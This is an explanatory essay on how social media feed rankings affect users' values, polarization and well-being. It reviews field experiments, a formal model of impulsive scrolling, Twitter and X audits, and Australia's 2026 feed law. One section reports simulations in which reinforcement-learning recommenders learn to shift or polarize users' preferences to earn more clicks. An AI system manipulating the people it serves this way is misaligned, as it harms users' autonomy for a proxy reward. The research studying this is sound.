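A feed can conflict with its users' values even when nothing is wrong with the posts themselves. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described a 2026 study which found that the more closely X's ranking followed people's behaviour, the further it drifted from what they cared about. According to Spider's Web, the researchers used a browser extension to record the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024, then compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held. The accounts people had chosen to follow generally matched their values, but the ranking more often promoted posts that did not. The posts people replied to showed a similar mismatch, which makes sense if people reply to disagree.

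### What happens when people see less of it?

An experiment can separate cause from correlation. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), recruited more than 700 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen part of the group. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts, and their own posts were less toxic.

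So some toxicity holds people's attention, and a platform that removes it can expect to lose income, at least for the first six weeks. The result on users' own posts suggests that toxicity is contagious. Hostile posts provoke hostile replies, which the ranking can count as engagement. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, though, and it hid posts without replacing them with anything better. A platform that replaced them with posts people liked might lose less income.

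Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media for a time. These experiments measure the effect of the whole product, including friends' news and adverts as well as the ranking. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran the first large one, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), before the 2018 American elections. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller one in Bosnia and Herzegovina, during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Allcott and a larger team then repeated the American experiment with many more people before the 2020 election, and published the results on politics in 2024 and on emotions in 2025.

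| Who was in the test | Time off the platform | Political or ethnic attitudes | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,660 US Facebook users, 2018 | 4 weeks | Overall polarization index down 0.16 SD, mainly through views on issues | Up 0.09 SD |
| 353 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 1 week | Regard for other ethnic groups *fell* | Improved |
| 19,857 US Facebook users, 2020 | 6 weeks | No significant change in polarization | Emotional state up 0.06 SD |
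| 15,585 US Instagram users, 2020 | 6 weeks | No significant change in polarization | Emotional state up 0.04 SD |

People felt slightly better in every case, but the political results conflicted. In 2018, people who left Facebook became less polarized but knew less about the news, and their feelings towards the opposing party did not clearly change. The Bosnian result was worst for people who lived among their own ethnic group. One explanation is that Facebook had been their main contact with other ethnic groups, and that offline conversation during a week of mourning was more hostile than their feeds.

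Some of the strongest evidence the platforms have is that six weeks without Facebook did not detectably change polarization. Reordering the posts on Facebook is therefore unlikely to have a larger effect in the same time.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta also allowed outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 campaign. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what they published, but Meta paid for the project and its staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

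Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts for three months from the feeds of a randomly chosen subset of a group of about 23,400 Facebook users. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and ended up knowing less about the news. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization or any other political attitude they measured, although Facebook's own staff had concluded that resharing spreads the worst material.

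The other experiment tested the fear that feeds trap people among those who agree with them. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) worked with a similar number of users and cut the share of posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side from 54% to 36%. The feed again changed in the intended direction, with slightly less uncivil language and less material from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had planned to test, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Users saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to engage with the ones they did see.

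These results fit what platform staff see in their own tests. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can reduce how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but usually change broad outcomes like well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

### Do the null results clear the platforms?

When the first of these studies came out in 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to the evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Several researchers think the experiments cannot support such a broad conclusion.

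One difficulty is that small effects take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups. That means 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1 SD, 6,400 for 0.05 and 40,000 for 0.02. Real surveys lose precision because people drop out and researchers have to reweight the answers. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of about 0.12 SD or more, but they could have missed an effect of 0.05 SD, which is as large as ranking changes usually produce.

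Whether such an effect would matter depends on what it is compared with. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month test of alternative rankings, which found an effect of only 0.03 SD on its polarization index, along with a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so a 1.5-degree fall would undo about two and a half years of growth, though the two sides would still be very far apart.

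The Meta experiments also compared the altered feeds with an unusual feed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency ranking measures around election day, in the middle of the experiments, and calculated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24%. They were criticising a chronological-feed experiment that ran at the same time, but the other two experiments used the same feeds for comparison. If Facebook was already suppressing the worst posts for everyone, removing more of them from one group's feeds would have had less effect than usual.

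The most serious objection is that the experiments measured only what happens when one person's feed changes and everybody else's stays the same. The roughly 23,000 people in them were about one in ten thousand of Facebook's American users. Their friends, and the newspapers and politicians they followed, kept writing for the ordinary ranking, since no author will change style for so few readers. If the ranking does harm by leading parties to attack more, that harm will reach treated and untreated users alike, and comparing the two groups will not reveal it.

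Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts a better ranking for everyone, because people who post would adapt to it and users would influence each other. The Polish party's account is consistent with this. So is research Narayanan cites, which found that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. But neither shows how much less angry the public would be under another ranking.

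Defenders of the platforms can reply that an effect that no experiment can detect is a poor basis for blame. Wider effects could also go in either direction. Authors who can no longer profit from outrage on one platform might take it to another, or find a form of outrage that the new formula misses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that when Facebook tried demoting political posts much more harshly, reputable news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose.

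Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had risen fastest among older Americans, who used the internet and social media least. They later compared twelve rich countries over four decades and found that affective polarization had grown most in the United States and had fallen in six of the others. Social media cannot be the main cause of a trend that began before it and is absent from many countries that use it. It could still have made the trend worse in some places, and older people may get online politics second-hand, through television and politicians who follow what is popular on Twitter.

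The null results do not hold for every platform or outcome. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction but did not change affective polarization. A platform can evidently influence what people think without making them dislike each other more, so a study that measures only affective polarization would miss this effect.

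To measure the effects on authors and whole networks, researchers would need to change the ranking for entire communities, such as all users in randomly chosen regions, and keep the change in place long enough for publishers and politicians to adapt. Only the platforms can run such a test, and they would have to accept any effect on their advertising income. Facebook effectively changed the ranking for everyone in 2018, but left no comparable countries on the old formula.

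## How can more engagement leave users worse off?

Advertising gives a platform a reason to seek more engagement than is good for its users, but removing advertising might not solve the problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare and still makes them worse off, because it infers what they want from what they do.

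They compare it to the host of a party who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Refilling it would be a safe guess if it had held salad, but with chips it may be a mistake.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective: it looks ahead and decides whether opening the app is worthwhile at all. The names come from psychology, but the model does not depend on any particular theory of the mind. The user goes through posts or videos one at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

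- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without reflecting. The paper's word for this quality is "moreishness".

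Suppose *q* is 0.9. After each item there is a one in ten chance that the user has had enough, so on average they want ten items, or 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The user may then be unable to stop straight away. They carry on for as long as each item triggers the impulse, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The reflective system gains nothing from the extra items and loses *W* on each. Adding the wanted and unwanted items together gives:

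session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 2, time elsewhere is worth 1, and *q* stays at 0.9. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Chance of impulse (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
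| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The platform can see session length but not net benefit. If it keeps testing content with a higher *p*, every test looks like a success until *p* reaches 10/11 (about 0.91), where sessions average 20 items and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point a far-sighted user stops opening the app, so the 29-item session in the last row never happens and engagement drops from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. They see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

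The user in this model correctly predicts how a visit will go, but someone who opens the app every evening expecting to stay five minutes could have the 29-item session again and again. The model also leaves out habit, which may be a large part of why people overuse their phones. For both reasons, it may understate how long a platform can keep making people worse off before they leave.

### When engagement is a good guide

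Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, sessions last 11 items. If better content keeps people interested for longer and raises *q* to about 0.944, sessions grow to 19 items, the same length as when *p* rose to 0.9. But the net benefit is now 17, compared with 1 in that earlier case, and a platform that looks only at session length can't tell the two cases apart.

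Moreish content can be good for people, because what grips them may also be what they enjoy. Suppose an item's value rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 0.4*p*. The net benefit then rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to 11 at *p* = 0.5, but falls to 4.6 at *p* = 0.9. In this case, a platform would be wrong to remove everything moreish, but maximising engagement would take it far past the point where users benefit most.

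Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. If the time spent on each video is worth 1 to the user, ten videos worth 2 each give a net benefit of 10. Twenty videos worth 1.25 each hold the user for twice as long but give a net benefit of only 5. This can happen when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Engagement might therefore be a reasonable objective for science videos and a bad one for celebrity gossip on the same platform.

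A platform can find out which kind of content it has in several ways. It can count visitors as well as minutes. In the example, a user whose time elsewhere is worth 1.5 instead of 1 gives up once *p* passes about 0.77, while the other user stays until 0.91. Between those values, the remaining sessions get longer as people with better things to do leave. The platform can also suggest a break. People who still want more will carry on, but those who were continuing on impulse get a chance to stop, so many departures after a break suggest that the content is moreish. Autoplay removes that chance, so if switching it on lengthens gossip sessions much more than science sessions, gossip is probably more moreish.

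The model shows only what can happen. It includes no estimate of *p* for any real app, and we would need data on actual posts to find out whether a real ranking departs from what its users say they want.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected such data from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid the page so that they could not read it yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the first ten tweets in the participant's chronological feed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets. Participants then answered questions about every tweet from the two sets, shuffled together. They could take part up to four times, which produced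 1,730 pairs of feeds.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
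| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

These differences are fairly large for research on feeds, but most tweets in both feeds were calm. The share of tweets expressing hostility to the opposing side rose from about 8.5% to 11.6%. Average expressed anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4.

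Earlier research had found that angry posts get more engagement, but a feed could also be angry because its user follows angry accounts. The chronological feed already reflects whom each person follows, so the extra anger in the ranked feed came from tweets that Twitter's software added or moved up. Because readers might misjudge an author's mood, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and the results were similar.

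Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore appears to have favoured what people did over what they said they wanted for political tweets, although the two conflicted little for tweets in general. Kleinberg and colleagues would expect the conflict over political tweets if those tweets are especially moreish, but the audit did not test whether impulse kept people reading.

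The effect on mood was also mixed. Readers of the ranked feed felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had predicted that the feed would leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back.

The audit recorded people's reactions to single tweets straight after they read them, but few people stop to assess each tweet as they scroll. Longer experiments, including those Meta allowed in 2020 and the seven-week test on X, found no change in affective polarization, so the worse feelings towards the other side that the audit found may fade within hours. The audit's participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

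### A feed rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each participant. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty, with ties broken at random. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody used the feed.

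The rebuilt feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the reader's opponents. It did not significantly improve how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's feed.

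The side effect may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. An engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side. A live platform would have to predict users' answers instead of using real ones.

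These effect sizes come from Twitter in early 2023, when its formula combined ten kinds of predicted engagement. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version X released in January 2026 replaces hand-designed features with a model based on Grok, the company's AI system. It still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Some later changes might reduce hostility. In July 2026, X began boosting users' replies in their friends' comment sections, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Mick found a rule in the December code, labelled "negativity" but switched off, that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, including those with more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Only a new audit could show whether today's ranking still adds as much anger.

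### Feeds that change what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that users' wants are fixed and that the platform misreads them. A feed might also increase engagement by changing what users want.

Whether a feed's ranking software is rewarded for changing what users like depends on how far ahead it optimises. A system that scores each post by the chance of an immediate click gains most by predicting the user correctly. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most total reward. If that reward is engagement over months, the software may do better by first showing posts that make the user easier to please later, even if those posts get few clicks.

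In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle, all starting in roughly the same place. Users in two other regions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose tastes moved there. Users tended to drift towards tastes that suited the content they expected to see, much as someone who expects a feed full of football might find it convenient to start liking football.

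The researchers measured the value of what users chose by their tastes at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
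| Looks far ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one of the predictable regions. The content it gave them had slightly negative value when judged by what they had wanted at the start. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, so looking only one step ahead did not remove the problem.

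The penalised version did well partly because its training rewarded the same measures later used to judge it. A more useful result is that a model trained only on records of what users had seen and chosen could predict the shifts well enough to put the penalised and unpenalised recommenders in the right order. A platform has such records, so it could in principle check a new ranking for shifts before releasing it.

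It would still have to decide which shifts in taste are bad. If it used people's starting tastes as the standard, it would count discovering jazz as harm, and Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that keeps people's preferences static. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), by contrast, explores "stationary preferences" as a possible objective. The random feed is meant to show how tastes would change without a recommender's influence, but it favours frequent posters, so it influences tastes too.

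In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political news recommender that learned to show users articles from the opposing side so that they would click more on their own side's articles later. The software made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and received a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each right-wing article shown to such a user raised their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%.

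In roughly the first quarter of the session, the software identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them the opposing side, although they rarely clicked. In the second half it collected clicks from the user, who had by then become more partisan. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, but not to centrists, because they did not react in this way. A simple comparison program, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. The software therefore ended up polarising people even though a much less manipulative approach would have lost few clicks.

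Neither simulation shows that any platform does this. The researchers designed both so that changing users would increase engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarising effect on research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. However, Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment cut posts from users' own side by a third without measurably changing their attitudes. If opposing views have little effect on real people, the strategy fails. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

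A company could also narrow its users' tastes unintentionally, without using reinforcement learning. Suppose its engineers try many small ranking changes and keep whichever ones raise retention most after a year. If some of those changes work by narrowing people's tastes, the engineers will keep them without knowing why they worked.

Surveys are a weaker safeguard when a feed has changed users' tastes, because those users may honestly answer that they want more of what it shows them. In the chips example, the guest who wishes the bowl would go away can say so.

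### Is the reflective self the real one?

The claim that engagement can leave people worse off requires a standard for "worse off". In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument that the reflective system's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences.

The numbers depend heavily on whether the impulsive system's pleasure counts as a benefit. At *p* = 0.9, if it doesn't count, the nine extra items reduce the user's net benefit by 9. If it does count and is worth 0.5 an item, the net benefit is 5.5 instead of 1, and even the 29-item session has a net benefit just above zero. A person who meant to spend the evening on a language course and laughed at dog videos instead has not obviously had a worse evening. People can plan too strictly, and in a survey they may describe the tastes they would like to have.

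One defence of the assumption is that users can value dog videos on reflection. If a user thinks an hour of them is a good use of a tired evening, that enjoyment is already part of *v*. Users who reflect can weigh the pleasure of the next video against sleep, work and friends, while users acting on impulse consider only the next video. That is a good reason to trust reflection more, provided that the user has reflected. A hurried tap on "yes" or "no" under a post may involve very little reflection. Behaviour is also sometimes deliberate, as when people avoid clicking on a post they would enjoy so that the feed won't fill up with similar ones.

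When people said which tweets they wanted for the rebuilt Twitter feed, they still favoured their own political side and did not reject attacks on the other. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference rather than a reflex. If so, a feed ranked by stated preference could be better for each user by their own standards without improving how political opponents see each other.

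Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have fixed preferences, citing psychological research which suggests that actions help create preferences as well as reveal them. Someone asked what they want before a session, just after it and a year later may give three different answers, and the feed may have influenced the last one.

A platform can recognise some cases in which engagement leaves users worse off. Someone who sets a time limit, overrides it every night and finally deletes the app was trying to use it less, so it would be a mistake to read their long sessions as satisfaction. It is harder to tell whether engagement is bad for someone who calls political arguments a waste of time but reads them every day and never changes a setting.

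## Is showing posts in order of time a solution?

A chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first, so the platform doesn't have to guess what users want, as it does when it ranks posts by their behaviour.

Supporters like a chronological feed partly because it is predictable. Users know why each post is there, and authors know that any follower who scrolls far enough will see their posts. It is also hard for a platform to slant in secret, because anyone can compare the feed with what the accounts have posted and notice if something is missing. Checking X's ranking, by contrast, means tracing about sixty predictions through incomplete code. A chronological feed should also be less absorbing, because users have finished when they reach the posts they saw last time, and no software has picked the next post to keep them scrolling.

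Chronological feeds may also be calmer. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, they contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feeds. Their obvious drawback is that they favour whoever posts most often. Researchers and platforms have tested them on real users several times, with results that neither side fully expected.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest academic test was part of the project that Meta ran with outside researchers during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who also ran the reshare experiment, recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They gave a randomly chosen part of each group a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the normal ranking. The results appeared in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

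People with the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They saw more political content on both platforms and less incivility on Facebook. The share of posts from sources that the researchers classed as untrustworthy rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or the other main political attitudes in the survey.

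The chronological feed removed Facebook's quality scores along with its engagement ranking, which may explain why untrustworthy content rose even if engagement ranking spreads bad material. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a feed ranked for engagement alone would have done.

The 70% figure may also be too high for ordinary times, because Facebook's emergency measures around election day had reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the measures cut it by at least 24%. If a 24% cut had lasted throughout the experiment, a chronological feed with 70% more misinformation than the ranked feeds would have had only about 30% more than a ranked feed usually has (0.76 × 1.7 ≈ 1.29). This estimate is rough because the measures covered only part of the three months.

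### The platforms' own tests

Companies had been running similar tests for years. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results, which the table shows alongside those of the 2020 experiment.

| Test of a chronological or nearly chronological feed | Use of the platform | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, internal test reported in 2018 | Time down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended | Not given |
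| Facebook, 2020, three months | Time down 20% | Share from untrustworthy sources up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020, three months | Time down 10% | Share from untrustworthy sources up 20% |
| Twitter, group kept off the ranking since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of borderline abusive posts up about 8% |

Facebook's 3% and 20% figures come from different years and slightly different feeds, but the 3% figure was still growing when the test ended. A launch test of a week or two would probably miss most of the fall.

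The last column gives shares, and a share can rise while the amount falls. Suppose a Twitter user with the ranked feed sees 1,000 posts, 50 of them borderline abusive. A user in the chronological group sees 620 posts, of which 5.4%, or about 33, are borderline abusive. The share is slightly higher in the chronological feed, but the user sees about a third fewer such posts. On Facebook, both the share and the number of untrustworthy posts rise. If 20 of every 1,000 posts in the ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, and the number of posts seen falls in proportion to time spent, the chronological user sees 800 posts, 27 of them untrustworthy. Someone concerned about abuse would probably count the abusive posts, while someone concerned about how people picture the news might care more about the share.

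Most of the companies' "chronological" groups still had some quality filters and diversity rules, so a strictly newest-first feed might do worse on quality than these groups did. The tests also did not measure effects on authors. If a whole platform switched, authors would lose any advantage from provoking replies and gain one from posting more often, and nobody has measured the net effect.

### Switching X's ranking on as well as off

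Guess and colleagues took ranking away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both removing and adding ranking on X in the summer of 2023, without X's help. X offered a "For you" tab, which it ranked and filled partly with strangers' posts, and a "Following" tab in order of time. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

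The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This produced two experiments. The first compares people who switched the ranking on with those who kept it off, among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed. The second compares people who switched the ranking off with those who kept it on, among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with those unlikely to be due to chance in bold.

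| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| All views on policy and current news (higher = more conservative) | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
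| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

About 25% of those who switched the ranking on called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely changing their views, though the sample was too small to be sure.

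Switching the ranking off did not reverse any of this. That part of the study had three times as many participants as the other, so a lack of participants can't be the reason. Its estimate for overall political views is precise enough to rule out a liberal shift close to 0.12 SD.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

The most likely explanation is the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27% against 21%) and far fewer from news outlets (11% against 27%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33% against 32%). Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, so the ranking favoured conservatives only in comparison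 with the chronological feed.

People who saw these activists in the ranked feed began to follow them. The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Those who had switched the ranking on followed more conservative activists than those who hadn't, by 0.18 SD, but did not follow more liberal accounts. Switching it off had no clear effect on whom people followed.

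The new accounts people follow after turning the ranking on also change their chronological feed, which consists of posts from the accounts they follow. After seven weeks with the ranking on, people's *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never turned it on, or roughly 24% of posts instead of 15%. This comes from the smaller group with the extension, so the exact size is uncertain. People who turn the ranking off keep the accounts they already follow and read their posts in a different order.

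Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen X's chronological feed differed from other users. They were older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and the result held, but they accept that no survey captures everything. People who want control over their feed might also react differently to what a ranking shows them. And because the ranked feed was the default, many of the chronological users had presumably seen it before. If that earlier exposure had a lasting effect, seeing the ranked feed again would have changed them less, unless it was promoting something new by 2023.

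Even with those doubts, the study changes how to read the 2020 experiment. Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the researchers switched some of them to newest-first for three months. The researchers found no change in these users' attitudes, which could mean that ranking had never affected them, or that it had and the effect persisted through the friends, pages and accounts they had added. The 2020 experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no group that switched from newest-first to ranked feeds.

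X's result may not apply to Facebook. Facebook's feed in 2020 relied heavily on friends, whom people mostly know from elsewhere, so the ranking had less influence over users' sources. The direction of the shift on X probably also depended on what X's ranking promoted in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could explain why people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, since leaving cuts off the accounts as well as the ranking. But the much larger deactivation experiments of 2020 found no significant change in polarization, so that suggestion is rather weakly supported.

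If chronological feeds are meant to reduce a platform's political influence, it seems to matter when users are offered them. Offering one to someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years may change little except how much time they spend on the platform, but offering one to a new user might prevent an effect that is hard to undo later. However, new users follow nobody, so their chronological feed starts empty. If the platform suggests accounts to follow, it can slant the feed through those suggestions, and checking that posts appear in order of time would not reveal the slant.

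### What Australia's law requires

Australia is about to try chronological feeds on a national scale. On 8 September 2026, its government published a plan for feeds alongside a draft law creating a "digital duty of care", a duty on online services to keep users safe. Reports of the plan disagreed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described it as a move to chronological defaults. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reported that a pop-up would let people opt out of ranking, and that most experts would have preferred ranking to be off until a user asked for it.

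The government's description supports the second account. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one with personalised recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The release uses both "opt in" and "opt out" for this choice, which may be how the confusion began. It does not mention chronological order. According to The Nightly's *Social media laws*, the communications minister, Anika Wells, has since said that the algorithm will not be an "opt-in" default, so people who ignore the notification will presumably keep their recommendations.

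The legal text is even vaguer. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's features work for them. The clause on these tools doesn't specify a default or an order for posts. The draft also defines a "recommender feature" as the ability to select material using any information tied to a user's account and then display it. Read literally, this definition covers even a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information tied to their account.

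Parliament passed the plan as an amended bill on 25 November 2026. So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, reports that platforms will have to let users turn algorithms off. The minister has announced a 12-month transition, and the government is consulting on rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the user's chosen feed is meant to open every time. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return the user to recommendations at the next visit.

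GeekRadar also notes that the law lets platforms decide how to order posts from followed accounts. Unless the minister's rules limit that freedom, a user who declines recommendations could still get a feed that the platform ranks for engagement, from a smaller pool of posts.

### Instagram's objection

Two days after the draft appeared, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said the feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers" (Constantin, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, 2026). He also warned that creators who rely on the app to find an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*, 2026).

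The 50% figure is well above the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020, but the two need not conflict. "As much as" describes the worst case, and engagement can fall more than time spent. Instagram has also come to rely more on posts from strangers, so limiting the feed to followed accounts now removes more of what people see than it did in 2020.

Mosseri is right about brands, at least for a strict newest-first feed. Constantin replies that Instagram created this problem, because its ranking rewarded professional accounts for posting in bulk. That may be true, but newest-first order rewards bulk posting even more directly, so these accounts would hardly cut back. A better reply is that Australia's plan does not require newest-first order. Instagram could instead give each followed account equal space, which would stop a brand that posts often from crowding out a friend's posts.

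The warning about creators is more convincing. A feed of followed accounts gives an unknown author almost no way to reach strangers except through reshares. Newcomers have to find an audience elsewhere, such as in search or a separate discovery tab, while established accounts keep theirs. Some users would also miss authors they would have liked.

### Is less time a cost or the aim?

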